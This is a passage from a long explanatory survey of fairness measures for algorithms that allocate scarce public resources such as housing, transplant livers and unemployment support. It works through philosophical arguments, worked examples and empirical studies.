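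1. The procedure is perfectly fair, because it uses the best possible evidence about each coin and ignores the room.
2. If a perfectly fair procedure can fail a measure, fairness does not require equality on that measure.
3. This procedure fails ten of the eleven measures that Hedden considers, all except calibration.
4. Fairness therefore does not require equality on any of those ten.

The coin case leaves open whether fairness requires calibration. Hedden's separate reason for calibration is that, without it, the same score would be evidence of different things for people in different groups.

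Most objections are to the first premise. One is that the procedure is fair only because nobody gains or loses from it. Hedden answers that even if prizes were attached to the predictions, nobody would be worse off because of their room. Another is that people are too unlike coins. A reply to Hedden, which its authors summarise for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, accepts that fairness does not require these measures in every system, but argues that his reasoning does not carry over to most automated decision systems in use today and that some of those systems may need the measures.

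The comparison with coins can fail for housing. A coin's label contains everything relevant to the prediction, but a housing score leaves out facts that a longer interview or better records would reveal, and it may leave out more of them for one group. A calibrated score can then shut out a whole group, as in the earlier case of thin records on B. The argument therefore depends heavily on the assumption that the evidence is as good as it could be, though this does not refute it, since Hedden accepts that calibration is probably not enough for fairness.

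### Long's argument against equal false positive rates

Long argues more directly against one measure, using the example of a teacher who marks papers from two classes. Each paper deserves either an A or a B. In the first class, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B, and in the second the numbers are reversed. Whenever the teacher gives a B, there is a 20% chance that the paper deserved an A.

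The teacher gives 10 Bs in the first class, 2 of them wrong, and 20 in the second, 4 of them wrong, so 20% of the Bs are wrong in each class. But among papers that deserved an A, 2 of 20 (10%) got a B in the first class and 4 of 10 (40%) in the second. A student from the second class complains that this is unfair.

Long thinks the complaint fails. The false positive rate could justify a complaint only if it gave the student a reason to prefer the other class. It does not, because the teacher marks both classes the same way and a B is wrong 20% of the time in each. If the unequal rates give nobody a valid complaint, they do not by themselves make the marking unfair.

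The argument is weakest where it claims that the student has no reason to prefer the other class. The 20% is the risk for someone who already has a B. A student who knows her paper deserves an A but hasn't received her mark would compare the 40% with the 10%. Long replies that the teacher does not know which papers deserve an A. If the teacher did know, and still had to give some of them a B, fairness would require an equal lottery among them. Without that knowledge, the teacher can equalise the rates only by giving different marks to papers that look equally good.

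A further point supports Long. If the teacher judges each paper on its own, moving a paper to the other class would not change its mark. In the same way, Scheme 1 gives a place to any applicant with a high score, whether they come from A or B. People in need in B do worse because more of them have middle or low scores. Their complaint is therefore better aimed at the score and whether the body could have recognised their need with better information.

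Long also argues that equal false positive rates can lead to absurd policies. Suppose a court used COMPAS to give money to people at high risk of rearrest. Equalising the false positive rates would mean setting a higher cut-off for Black defendants, so some of them would be denied money that white defendants at the same risk received. A defender of equal error rates could reply that false positives matter when selection is a burden and recall matters when it is a benefit. This reply answers the example about money, but not the one about grades, where a wrong B is a burden.

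Long proposes instead setting the cut-off according to how bad each kind of mistake is. If missing someone is four times as bad as selecting someone needlessly, the decision-maker should select anyone whose chance of having the condition is above one in five. Different cut-offs for different groups are justified if mistakes harm one group more, and Long thinks this may be true of detaining Black defendants before trial. This is hard to apply to housing, because the number of flats available sets the cut-off. Under Scheme 1, nobody in the middle band gets a flat, although half the people in that band are in need.

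### Hellman's argument for looking at error rates

Hellman starts from the difference between what to believe about people and how to treat them. A medical test is used on 100 Greens and 100 Blues.

| | Greens | Blues |
|---|---|---|
| Sick, positive test | 60 | 16 |
| Healthy, positive test | 20 | 5 |
| Sick, negative test | 6 | 22 |
| Healthy, negative test | 14 | 57 |

A positive result is right about 75% of the time in both groups, so a doctor should trust it equally in both. But the test detects 91% of sick Greens and only 42% of sick Blues, and it gives false positives to 59% of healthy Greens and 8% of healthy Blues.

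Hellman argues that equal precision settles only what we should believe. Fairness usually concerns actions, so equal precision cannot show that the groups are treated fairly. The ratio of false positive rates to false negative rates is more relevant. For Greens, the false positive rate is about six times the false negative rate, while for Blues it is about one seventh. If these rates came from a parole tool, its errors would mostly harm Greens through needless detention and benefit Blues through mistaken release.

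Hellman treats an unequal ratio as a reason to suspect that the data are biased or that the tool is adding to an earlier injustice, not as unfair in itself. Hedden also allows that unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness, so their positions are closer than they first appear. The ratio also differs between Hedden's two rooms, where nothing unfair has happened, so Hellman and Hedden mainly disagree about how strong the evidence is. Its strength will vary from scheme to scheme, and a public body can investigate it by checking how its records came about.

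Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, propose a weaker condition than calibration, called spanning, which can hold alongside equal error rates even when base rates differ. Every calibrated score satisfies spanning, but a score that satisfies only spanning may mean different things for different groups, which calibration is meant to prevent.

### Fair predictions and fair allocations

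Hedden's conclusion is about predictions, and a fair prediction can still be used to make an unfair decision. Hedden compares this to a congestion charge, which reduces traffic but costs poorer drivers a larger share of their income. A city could keep the charge and cut taxes for people on low incomes. Likewise, a public body could keep a calibrated score and deal with inequality by using different cut-offs or providing more places. Hedden accepts that such measures may be politically impossible, and that it can then be right to change the algorithm even if its predictions are fair.

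In the invented example, all three schemes use the same calibrated score, so someone who accepts everything Hedden says about prediction still has to choose between them. Moving from Scheme 1 to Scheme 3 gives flats to 45 more people in need in B and 72 fewer in A. Long would object to the separate cut-offs, which treat people at the same risk differently, unless mistakes did more harm to B. Someone who thinks everyone in need has an equal claim to a flat could accept that 27 fewer of them get one overall, because a person in need would then have the same chance in either group.

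## Measures of benefit and outcome

Services differ and people respond to them differently, but the measures so far treat a place as worth the same to everyone who gets one. One family may need only a few months' help with rent, while a man with an addiction may lose his flat within weeks unless a caseworker visits. A scheme could select two groups at equal rates and still do far more for one of them. Measures of benefit compare how much the groups gain from the help they receive, and measures of outcome compare how their members fare afterwards.

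In *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (2022), Mashiat, Gitiaux and colleagues examine a homelessness system with three services. Transitional housing provides up to 24 months of accommodation with intensive support. Rapid rehousing provides a rented home for six months without that support, and an emergency shelter provides a bed for a month or two at most. The researchers estimate that transitional housing would work best for 85% of households without children but only 16% of those with children, most of whom (67%) would do best in rapid rehousing. Every household in the data received one of the three services, so the share of each group selected for a service is a poor measure of how well the system treated that group.

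### Improvement, regret and their ratio forms

Mashiat and colleagues score each service by a household's chance of staying out of the homelessness system for the next two years. Suppose a household's chance is 50% after a shelter stay, 55% after rapid rehousing and 60% after transitional housing, and it receives rapid rehousing. Four measures describe how well the household did.

| Measure | Calculation | This household |
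|---|---|---|
| Improvement | Chance with the service received − chance with the worst service | 5 points |
| Regret | Chance with the best service − chance with the service received | 5 points |
| Gain | Chance with the service received ÷ chance with the worst service | 1.10 |
| Shortfall | Chance with the service received ÷ chance with the best service | 0.92 |

Higher values are better for every measure except regret. This is true of shortfall, despite its name. A system is fair by one of these measures if the measure's average is the same in each group.

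If the worst option is no help at all, improvement measures how much better off the scheme made someone. Regret measures how much better off they would have been with the best option. A mother who got a shelter bed may be better off than with no help, but she still missed out if a rented home would have kept her family housed.

### Why improvement and regret conflict

For any one household, improvement and regret always add up to the distance between its best and worst options:

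improvement + regret = best chance − worst chance

In the example the sum is ten points, whichever service the household receives. The right side is the household's maximum possible gain, and the body cannot change it by reassigning services. Averaging over each group and subtracting one group's averages from the other's gives:

gap in improvement + gap in regret = gap in maximum possible gain

The gaps in improvement and regret can both be zero only if the two groups have the same maximum gain on average. Otherwise, the body can only choose how to divide the difference in maximum gain between the two gaps. Mashiat and colleagues also prove that if the maximum gains differ, and each group would improve more than the other under some allocation, then some allocation favours one group on improvement and the other on regret.

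Such reversals occurred in the actual assignments of 3,375 households in one US metropolitan area, using records from 2007 to 2014. The average maximum gain was 4 percentage points for households with children and 7 for those without. Households without children improved on their worst option by 1.3 points more than households with children did, so improvement favours them. But they also fell short of their best option by 1.6 points more, so regret favours households with children. The two gaps add up to 2.9 points, which matches the 3-point difference in maximum gain apart from rounding.

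Households without children do better on one measure and worse on the other because the choice of service matters more to them. Equal improvement would be a poor target here because families can gain only 0.04 on average, even if each gets its best service. The body would have to limit the average gain for households without children to no more than 0.04 as well, at least 0.03 less than they could gain.

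The two measures also disagree about whether the system favoured Black or white men. Black men improved on their worst option by 0.02 more than white men, so an auditor who reported only improvement would conclude that the system favoured Black men. But Black men also fell short of their best option by 0.009 more. Improvement and shortfall add up to the maximum gain, which was therefore about 0.029 higher for Black men. Transitional housing was the best service for 95% of Black men and 80% of white men, so a shortage of it would hurt Black men more.

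### How far to trust the estimates

Nobody can observe how a household would have fared in the two services it did not receive, so a statistical model estimates the chances from the records of similar households. Caseworkers reserved transitional housing for people with greater needs, so the estimated effect of that service may partly reflect the needs of the people who got it. Picking the highest and lowest of three uncertain estimates also tends to exaggerate the difference between them. These errors do not affect the identity, which is arithmetic, but gaps of one or two percentage points could easily be wrong.

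Kube, Das and Fowler, in *Community- and Data-Driven Homelessness Prevention and Service Delivery*, applied a similar model to records of 10,043 households in St. Louis from 2009 to 2014, before federal rules required services there to assess and rank applicants. They estimated that transitional housing lowered the chance of returning by an average of two percentage points compared with rapid rehousing, but the estimate was uncertain, with a plausible range from a 12-point reduction to a seven-point increase.

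Differences between types of household were more useful. Households with at least two of three problems (alcohol, drugs and disability) were about six percentage points less likely to return after transitional housing. Families with children but without such combined problems did about three percentage points better in rapid rehousing. Kube and colleagues turned this into a simple rule that offers each type its better service first and uses a lottery for most other households. In a simulation, the rule cut the share of households returning from 27.8% to 26.8% at the same cost. Choosing the best service for every household would have cut it to 25.6% but cost 25% more. Households headed by women did worse than others under every allocation tested, though the rule reduced their disadvantage.

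### Differences or ratios

Using ratios instead of differences can also change the verdict. Mashiat and colleagues simulate two groups and three services. Members of the first group have chances of about 20%, 30% and 40% in the three services, and members of the second have chances of about 40%, 50% and 63%. If the body assigns services at random, the average chance is 30% in the first group and 51% in the second. If we ignore the small variation within each group, the four measures give the following results.

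| | First group | Second group | Group favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement | 10 points | 11 points | Second |
| Regret | 10 points | 12 points | First |
| Gain | 1.50 | 1.28 | First |
| Shortfall | 0.75 | 0.81 | Second |

Improvement and gain both compare a person's outcome with their worst option, but they favour different groups because improvement is a difference and gain is a ratio. If someone's chance of avoiding a return to homelessness rises by ten percentage points, that is a 50% increase from a starting chance of 20% but a 25% increase from 40%. Gain therefore gives more credit for helping people whose chances were poor to begin with. A body that wants to prevent as many returns as possible should use improvement, because a ten-point rise prevents ten returns per hundred people in either group.

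The proofs about ratios are less general than the identity because they cover only simplified populations with two types of people, although gain and shortfall also disagreed in the real data.

### Equal places and unequal outcomes

Improvement and regret compare what people got with what they could have got. An outcome measure records only what happened to them, for example whether they became homeless again. In Los Angeles, equal access to supportive housing had not given Black clients equal outcomes. Jo and colleagues argue that equal outcomes overall are a stronger requirement than equal outcomes among people with the same score. The weaker requirement protects only people with matching scores and does not account for one group having more members at high risk.

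They show that equal allocation rates (statistical parity) and equal outcomes can hold together only in exceptional circumstances. The share of a group that comes to harm depends on three things:

share harmed = share who would be harmed without help − allocation rate × average reduction in risk among those selected

In the invented example, 47% of A and 35% of B would come to harm without a flat. If both groups have the same allocation rate, their outcomes are equal only if:

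allocation rate × (reduction in A − reduction in B) = 12 percentage points

Jo and colleagues state the condition using each group's average benefit, which is equivalent if the people selected are typical of their group. Scheme 2 houses 20% of each group, so to close the 12-point gap in outcomes, a flat would have to reduce risk by 60 points more for the people selected in A than for those in B. If a flat instead prevents half of the harm that would otherwise occur, the reductions are 40 points in A and 32.5 in B, and the gap shrinks only to 10.5 points.

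The table shows the outcomes under each scheme, with a fourth scheme that makes them equal.

| | Places for A and B | Share harmed in A and B | People harmed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No flats | 0 and 0 | 47% and 35% | 820 |
| Scheme 1 | 300 and 100 | 35% and 31% | 660 |
| Scheme 2 | 200 and 200 | 39% and 28.5% | 675 |
| Scheme 3 | 210 and 190 | 38.6% and 28.8% | 674 |
| Equal outcomes | 362 and 38 | 33.5% and 33.5% | 669 |

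Of the original three schemes, Scheme 1 has the most unequal allocation rates and the closest to equal outcomes. Fully equal outcomes would require allocation rates of 36% and 4%. The body would have to turn away 62 people in B's high band, who have an 80% chance of harm, and house 62 people in A's middle band, who have a 50% chance.

Scheme 1 also illustrates that ranking people by a perfectly calibrated vulnerability score usually leaves outcomes unequal. People at equal risk have an equal chance of a flat, but A still has more people at high risk. Even if all 2,000 applicants got a flat, 23.5% of A and 17.5% of B would come to harm.

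A vulnerability score also does not measure how well the help works. Flats might prevent only a quarter of the harm in A, perhaps because landlords there evicted people more readily. In that case 41% of A would come to harm under Scheme 1 instead of 35%, but the score would remain just as well calibrated.

### Using predicted benefit or group membership

An organisation that wants more equal outcomes could consider more than vulnerability. Jo and colleagues prove that for any rule based only on a vulnerability score, there is a rule that also uses predicted benefit and leaves gaps in outcomes no larger, and in some cases smaller. Using other facts about applicants can narrow the gaps further, and using group membership can narrow them most.

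Prioritising people by predicted benefit may still not equalise outcomes between groups. Jo and colleagues consider two groups in which 60% and 40% of people would do well without help, with applicants divided into two levels of need. Suppose help raises the chance of doing well by 50 points at the level of greater need, which contains 40% of the better-off group and 70% of the worse-off group. Helping everyone at that level raises the groups' results by 20 and 35 points, which reduces the gap between them from 20 points to five. Helping people at the other level as well would widen the gap, because that level contains a larger share of the better-off group. No rule that treats everyone at the same level alike can close the remaining five-point gap.

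A rule that uses group membership could close the gaps between groups by helping fewer people from the better-off group. But the law usually forbids this, and Jo and colleagues warn that even a well-meant rule of this kind may be discriminatory. The 62 people in B who lose their flats in the equal-outcomes scheme would have a strong complaint, since they are at greater risk than the people who replace them. Ranking people by predicted benefit avoids naming a group but can still move the most vulnerable people down the list.

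These results assume that the body can change who gets help but cannot improve the help itself, so they may overstate how hard it is to reach equal outcomes. If tenants from one group lose their homes because of hostile landlords or too little support after moving in, the body could tackle those problems without changing anyone's place in the queue.

### Ranking by need or by expected benefit

If a flat prevents the same fraction of harm for everyone, the people at greatest risk also benefit most, so the body does not have to choose between need and benefit. It does have to choose when flats work better for people at moderate risk. Suppose flats prevent 30% of the harm in the high band, where many people need medical care that a flat does not provide, and 70% in the middle band. A flat then lowers risk by 24 percentage points in the high band and 35 in the middle band.

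| | Ranking by need | Ranking by benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the 400 places | Everyone in the high band | 400 of the 600 people in the middle band, by lottery |
| Allocation rates in A and B | 30% and 10% | 20% and 20% |
| People saved from harm | 96 | 140 |
| Share harmed in A and B | 39.8% and 32.6% | 40% and 28% |

Ranking by benefit prevents more harm and happens to equalise the allocation rates, but it widens the gap in outcomes. It also leaves all 400 people at greatest risk without a flat.

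Evidence from anti-poverty programmes suggests that this conflict is real. In *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2025) studied cash transfers in rural Kenya and concluded that giving money only to the most deprived was unattractive unless the decision-maker had an extreme preference for redistribution. In the sample of 4,749 eligible households in Haushofer and colleagues' 2022 working paper, the half predicted to be most deprived would have consumed 45% less per person without the money than the half predicted to gain most. But the money raised consumption by 64% more in the half predicted to gain most.

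The two rankings also favoured different age groups. Households headed by middle-aged people were more likely to be among those that gained most, while households headed by the young and the old were more likely to be deprived. Allocating by benefit instead of need would therefore have created an age gap that a comparison of total consumption would not show. The researchers caution that the results come from one programme in one place, and that a government could aim one programme at those who gain most and another at the most deprived.

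*Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) used data from five randomised trials of grants to very poor families in India, job training, smaller school classes, acupuncture for headaches and a treatment for sore throats after surgery. People at higher risk tended to benefit more in most of the trials, but benefits varied widely among people at the same risk.

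The researchers then simulated accurate predictions of benefit by giving a model part of each person's result in advance. Ranking by benefit did much better than ranking by risk in all five trials. To prefer ranking by risk, a policymaker would usually have had to value a gain for someone at the 75th percentile of risk at least 4.5 times as much as the same gain for someone at the 25th. But some of this advantage may be luck, since the model partly picked people who had already done well.

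When only the information available beforehand was used, ranking by benefit was clearly better in just one trial, on class sizes. A public body would also have only that information, and would often be worse off because most have no trial data. Sharma and Wilder nevertheless found that biased data did less damage than a lack of informative data. They suggest that large administrative datasets could be more useful for predicting benefit than people had assumed.

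### The case for need

Ranking people by need has a practical advantage over ranking them by benefit, because need is easier to estimate. Records made before a programme began show who comes to harm without help, but not who would have benefited from it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) makes this point and adds that there can be strong moral reasons to put people at the highest risk first, even if others would gain more. Many people also think those who are worst off deserve help most, which makes a ranking by need easier to defend in public.

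Sharma and Wilder acknowledge that their comparison leaves out reasons of this kind, because it judges a scheme only by its results. Someone who thinks that being in danger gives a person a claim to help would not accept that a person in the high band should lose a flat because flats work better for somebody else. A defender of ranking by benefit could answer that the people in the middle band whom the flats would have saved are also in danger, and that there are more of them. In the example above, ranking by need leaves 44 of them unsafe.

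Ranking by benefit can also penalise people for disadvantages that others have imposed on them. The Kenyan study notes that marginalised groups may lack the market opportunities that let other households make good use of the money. If landlords evict members of one group more often, a housing model could estimate that flats benefit that group less and rank its members lower. The opposite can also happen, as estimates by Mashiat and colleagues suggest that Black men had more to gain from the right service than white men did.

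Existing programmes often put need first. Liu, Ling and Lin (2026), in *Who Is Prioritized?*, studied Dibao, China's minimum-income benefit, using a survey of 3,102 households that were not receiving it in 2017, 265 of which were receiving it two years later. They used household characteristics and predicted gains in spending on food and education to model who received the benefit. The model lost about a third of its explanatory power when they stopped it from favouring poorer households, but less than 5% when they removed the predicted gains.

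This is weaker evidence about officials' priorities than it seems. The gains were predicted from the same seven characteristics that were already in the model, so removing the predicted gains took away little information. Dibao also has an income limit, so income was bound to matter. The study describes what the programme does and cannot show whether a different ranking would have done more good.

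For a body such as Allegheny County, which has past records but no trial of its housing, need is the safer basis for a ranking. The body should still test whether its help works for the people at the top of the list. If it does not, those people need a different service.

### Livers in the United Kingdom

The United Kingdom's National Liver Offering Scheme ranks patients by a transplant benefit score to decide who is offered a donated liver. NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, defines transplant benefit as a patient's expected survival with a particular liver minus their expected survival without a transplant. The score therefore accounts for need, because patients who would die soon without a transplant have more to gain, and for how well the liver is likely to work for them.

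The scheme achieved its main aims at first. Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024) report in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* that deaths on the waiting list fell in the first two years, while survival after transplants did not worsen. But Narayanan, Wang and colleagues argue in *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that some younger patients seemed unable to get a liver however ill they were.

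One likely reason is that the score counts survival over only five years. Suppose a 30-year-old would live for three years without a transplant and 40 with one, while a 65-year-old would live for one year without and 15 with. The younger patient gains more over a lifetime (37 years against 14), but the older patient gains more within five years (four years against two) and so comes first. The body has to choose some period, and here its choice reverses the order.

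PSC Support's *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025) called for a review of how the score weights age and for quality of life to count in the decision. PSC (primary sclerosing cholangitis) is a liver disease that doctors often diagnose in people in their twenties or thirties. According to PSC Support's September 2025 statement, *NLOS*, a draft of the scheme's official review recommended a score based on need that would include quality of life as well as the risk of death, and recommended against using age as an unadjusted factor. The charity supported both proposals but agreed with the review that there is not yet a well-tested way to measure quality of life for this purpose. In late 2025, NHS Blood and Transplant (2025) was still evaluating and making changes in response to the review.

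## How scarcity and the cut-off change the measured disparity

If a public body loses half its places, it has to raise the cut-off, even if its applicants and their scores stay the same. This changes the measured disparity between two groups, which can appear to grow or shrink depending on whether the auditor reports a ratio or a difference.

### Ratios and differences at a rising cut-off

Suppose two groups of equal size have scores that follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. The average score is 0.8 in the first group and 0.3 in the second.

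| Cut-off | Selection rates | Ratio of selection rates | Difference | Ratio of rejection rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.8% and 61.8% | 1.3 | 17 points | 1.80 |
| 1 | 42.1% and 24.2% | 1.7 | 18 points | 1.31 |
| 2 | 11.5% and 4.5% | 2.6 | 7 points | 1.08 |
| 3 | 1.39% and 0.35% | 4.0 | 1 point | 1.01 |

When the cut-off rises from 2 to 3, the disparity grows if measured as the ratio of selection rates but shrinks if measured as the difference between them. It barely changes if measured by comparing how often the scheme turns each group away.

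The difference between the two groups' selection rates must eventually shrink as the cut-off rises, because both rates approach zero. It is still useful because it shows how many people the disparity affects. If the second group had the first group's selection rate, about 70 more of every 1,000 of its members would get a place at a cut-off of 2, but only about 10 more at a cut-off of 3.

Moon and Guha (2026), in *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, associate the difference between groups' selection rates with the planner's view and the ratio of those rates with the applicant's. Using 2024 data on people in shelters in a large North American city, they considered a hypothetical rule that houses families before single adults. If there were places for 5% of the shelter population, 5.5% of refugee claimants and 4.4% of everyone else would get one. A planner might accept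 a gap of about one percentage point, but a person who is not a refugee claimant would see that claimants were 26% more likely to get a place.

The advantage would fall to 13% if families had a fixed 70% of the places and single adults had 30%. Fixed shares also keep the ratio steady as places become scarcer. Halving the number of places halves every group's rate, as long as no category has more places than people.

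Ratios can be erratic when one rate is close to zero. Moon and Guha give the example of selection rates of 40% and 1%. Adding one percentage point to each leaves the difference at 39 points but cuts the ratio from 40 to about 20. A few extra places could therefore look like a large improvement in the ratio.

### The scaling law

Moon, Tamura and Guha (2026), in *The Accuracy Trap*, work out how quickly the ratio grows. In their model, each person has a true risk, which follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The groups' averages differ by Δ. The scheme sees only a score:

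score = ρ × true risk + √(1 − ρ²) × random noise

Here ρ is the score's accuracy, from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a perfect measure of risk. If *t* is the cut-off and *D* is the ratio of selection rates, then at high cut-offs:

ln *D* ≈ *t* × ρ × Δ + a constant

The result comes from the shape of the bell curve, whose height at a distance *x* from the average is proportional to e^(−*x*²/2). When the cut-off is far above a group's average, the share of the group above it is roughly the curve's height at the cut-off divided by the cut-off's distance from that average. Dividing one group's share by the other's cancels the *t*² terms, leaving *t* × ρ × Δ and a term that does not depend on the cut-off in the exponent.

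In the table above, ρ is 1 and Δ is 0.5, so the law implies that raising the cut-off by one multiplies the ratio by e^0.5, or 1.65. The ratio actually grows 1.55-fold when the cut-off rises from 2 to 3, and 1.59-fold when it rises from 3 to 4, so the approximation is already fairly close.

Because the three terms multiply, a more accurate score widens the ratio most when places are scarce. Suppose accuracy fell to 0.5 but the body still had places for 8% of people, as it did at a cut-off of 2. The selection rates would be about 10% and 6%, and the ratio would fall from 2.6 to 1.6. Moon and colleagues call this effect the Accuracy Trap, and describe imprecision as an unintentional buffer for the group that the scheme selects less often.

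The buffer makes the scheme worse at selecting high-risk people. In this example, the average true risk of the people selected falls from about 2.5 to 1.5, compared with 0.55 for everyone. With the less accurate score, the selected group's average risk is therefore only about half as far above the overall average.

### Tests on child-welfare and cancer records

Moon and colleagues checked the law in a simulation with the same two bell curves and in two sets of real records. The first set covered 583 families involved with a child-welfare agency in Toronto. A language model classified 37,201 case notes by whether they showed progress towards the family's goals, and a family's risk score was the share of its notes that showed no progress. The second set covered 135,482 Black and white breast cancer patients in the United States, whom a statistical model ranked by their risk of dying of the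 disease within five years.

| | Selecting 25% of people | Ratio | Selecting 5% of people | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation: higher and lower average | 32.9% and 17.1% | 1.9 | 7.4% and 2.6% | 2.9 |
| Toronto: inner and outer city | 32.6% and 21.5% | 1.5 | 9.1% and 3.2% | 2.9 |
| Breast cancer: Black and white patients | 37.3% and 23.3% | 1.6 | 8.8% and 4.5% | 2.0 |

The ratio rose with scarcity in all three cases, while the difference in percentage points fell. The Toronto ratio is very uncertain, though, because it is based on only 29 families (five per cent of 583), about 16 from the inner city and 13 from the outer city. The underlying ratio could be anywhere from about 1.4 to nearly 6.

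The evidence about accuracy is weaker than the evidence about scarcity. The researchers added random noise to the existing scores rather than comparing more and less accurate scores in use. This was bound to narrow the gap because it made the ranking partly random. Real mistakes, unlike this noise, can follow a pattern, as those of Amsterdam's caseworkers did. The amount of noise is also hard to interpret. As written, the formula adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 to Toronto scores with a standard deviation of about 0.23. Unless the researchers rescaled the scores first, noise would account for about four fifths of the variation even at an accuracy of 0.9.

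### When a larger ratio reflects real need

In the cancer records, 10.7% of Black patients and 5.5% of white patients died of the disease within five years, a ratio of 1.96. When the model selected only 5% of patients, it selected Black patients 2.0 times as often as white patients, so scarcity had brought the selection ratio close to the ratio of deaths. If the places were for treatment that could prevent those deaths, a scheme that put need first should produce a ratio of about this size. Adding noise to reduce it would take places from people who were more likely to die.

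Moon and colleagues call a group disadvantaged if the scheme selects it less often, so here white patients are the disadvantaged group. They acknowledge that this label can conflict with historical disadvantage, and that whether a larger ratio does harm depends on facts outside the model.

In Toronto, no separate measure shows whether families in the inner city needed more help. Perhaps they did, or perhaps staff there recorded progress less often. Scarcity magnifies the effect of a gap in scores whether or not the gap reflects a real difference in need. If the two groups in the first table had the same average risk and a biased survey had created the half-point gap, the first group would still get four times as many places as the second at a cut-off of 3. Testing a score against outside evidence of need is therefore more urgent when places are scarce.

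### Knowing less about one group

So far both groups' scores have been equally accurate. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (Bachmat and Livni Navon, 2026) examines cases where a body knows more about one group than another. When there are few places, the better-documented group can take almost all of them, as in the earlier example where the records on B were thin.

Suppose two groups each have 1,000 members, of whom 100 are in need, and the body has 100 places. It can use its records on the first group to pick out 100 people, 80 of whom are in need. It has no useful records on the second group, so it can only choose people from that group at random.

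| Aim | Places for each group | People in need reached |
|---|---|---|
| Reach as many people in need as possible | 100 and 0 | 80 |
| Equal allocation rates | 50 and 50 | 45 |
| Equal recall | 11 and 89 | 18 |

Equal recall sends most of the places to the group that the body knows least about, because eight places there reach only as many people in need as one place in the first group. Bachmat and Livni Navon prove that this tendency is general when base rates are equal and the body can identify more high-risk people in one group. Their "price of fairness" is the number of people in need whom the body could have reached, divided by the number it reaches under the fairness rule. For equal recall, this ratio is about 4.5 here, and they show that it has no upper limit in general.

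Equal recall cost far less in the four programmes that Rodolfa and colleagues studied, where the models had useful information about every group.

Bachmat and Livni Navon propose a weaker standard, achievable equal opportunity. For each group, it compares the number of people in need whom the body reaches with the number it could have reached by giving that group every place. In the example, those maximums are 80 and 10. Under this standard, the body would give each group 50 places and reach 40 and 5 people, half of each maximum. With two groups, a body that follows the standard always reaches at least half as many people in need as it could without the standard.

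This standard wrongly treats the body's ignorance about a group as a fact about the group. The scheme would pass even though a person in need would have a 40% chance of getting a place if they belonged to the first group and a 5% chance if they belonged to the second. A body that used this standard would have less reason to collect better records on the second group, although better records would help far more than dividing the same 100 places differently.

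### When capacity sets the cut-off

An organisation may want to choose its cut-off by weighing one kind of mistake against another, as Long recommends, but have too few places to use the cut-off it prefers. Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness*, tested how often this happens. They assigned weights to missed cases, needless selections and the gap in recall between groups, then calculated the cut-off that each set of weights favoured. If that cut-off would have selected too many people, they raised it to fit the limit. They applied the same cut-off to everyone because separate ones can be illegal. US employment law, for example, forbids separate cut-offs by race or sex.

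The tests used three standard datasets, on income, reoffending and diabetes. When there were places for 25% of people, this limit, rather than the weights, determined the cut-off in 80.8% of 9,000 test runs. That figure depends heavily on the choice of weights. In a separate analysis, the limit determined the cut-off 32% of the time when missed cases had a weight of 0.5, and 98% of the time when they had a weight of 2.

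When capacity increased from places for 10% of people to places for 40%, average recall rose from 26% to 68%, and the gap in recall between groups fell from 14 percentage points to 11. In these tests, scarcity made the disparity worse whether it was measured as a difference or a ratio. Finding money for more places may achieve more than spending months debating the weights.

### Choosing which jobseekers to help

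An organisation can also change the measured disparity by choosing a different part of the ranking. Kern, Bach and colleagues (2021) show this with German employment records in *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*. They trained models to predict which newly unemployed people would still be out of work a year later, then tested them on 89,710 spells of unemployment that began in 2016. The models did not use gender or nationality.

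The researchers compared three rules for offering support. Two selected the people at highest risk, either the top 10% or the top 25%. The third selected the middle 50%, modelled on an Austrian system that reportedly focused on people with middling job prospects. These are the results for the most accurate model.

| | Non-German rate minus German rate | Women's rate minus men's rate |
|---|---|---|
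| Became long-term unemployed | −2 points | +1 point |
| Selected in the top 10% | −6 points | +3 points |
| Selected in the top 25% | −12 points | +7 points |
| Selected in the middle 50% | +23 points | −3 points |

All three rules used the same predictions. Non-German jobseekers did worse under the high-risk rules and much better under the middle rule because more of their scores fell in the middle of the range. Among people with a high school diploma, the three gaps between non-Germans and Germans were smaller, at −3, −7 and +19 points, but still changed direction.

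The false negative rates reversed as well. In an updated version of the study, *When Small Decisions Have Big Impact* (2024), Kern and colleagues found that the high-risk rules were more likely to miss non-Germans who became long-term unemployed, while the middle rule was more likely to miss Germans who did. These results are for a possible scheme, since Germany's employment service still relied on caseworkers' assessments at the time.

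Kern and colleagues concluded that the strictest rule, which selects the top 10%, came closest to the true difference between the groups, since its gap was 6 points, compared with 12 under the top-25% rule and a true gap of 2. Ratios lead to the opposite conclusion. If a fifth of the jobseekers were non-German, the top-10% rule would select about 5% of them and 11% of Germans, a ratio of 0.46. The top-25% rule would select about 15% and 27%, a ratio of 0.56, which is closer to the ratio of about 0.85 in actual long-term unemployment. The top-25% rule would have the closer ratio whatever the share of non-Germans.

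Selecting more non-Germans does not by itself make the middle rule fairer. The rule excludes the quarter of jobseekers at greatest risk, which makes sense only if the support does little for them. Kern and colleagues also warn that selection can be a burden if it forces someone onto an unsuitable programme.

### The case for partly random selection

Under Scheme 1 in the invented housing example, 500 people in need have no chance of a flat because their scores are in the middle or low band. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, argue that this wrongs these people. They draw on the philosopher John Broome's view that when several people have a claim to something and not all can have it, giving each a chance respects their claims. They add that always choosing the same kind of people stops a decision-maker from learning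 about the others.

Partial lotteries are already common. Ireland uses them to choose between university applicants with the same score, according to *Smart Lotteries in School Choice* (2026). *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) reports that the British Academy, the Volkswagen Foundation and other research funders draw lots among proposals that pass a quality threshold. Moon and colleagues suggest a lottery among all child welfare cases above a certain score. The table applies three kinds of lottery to the 400 flats in the invented example. In the weighted lottery, each person's chance is proportional to the share of people in need in their band.

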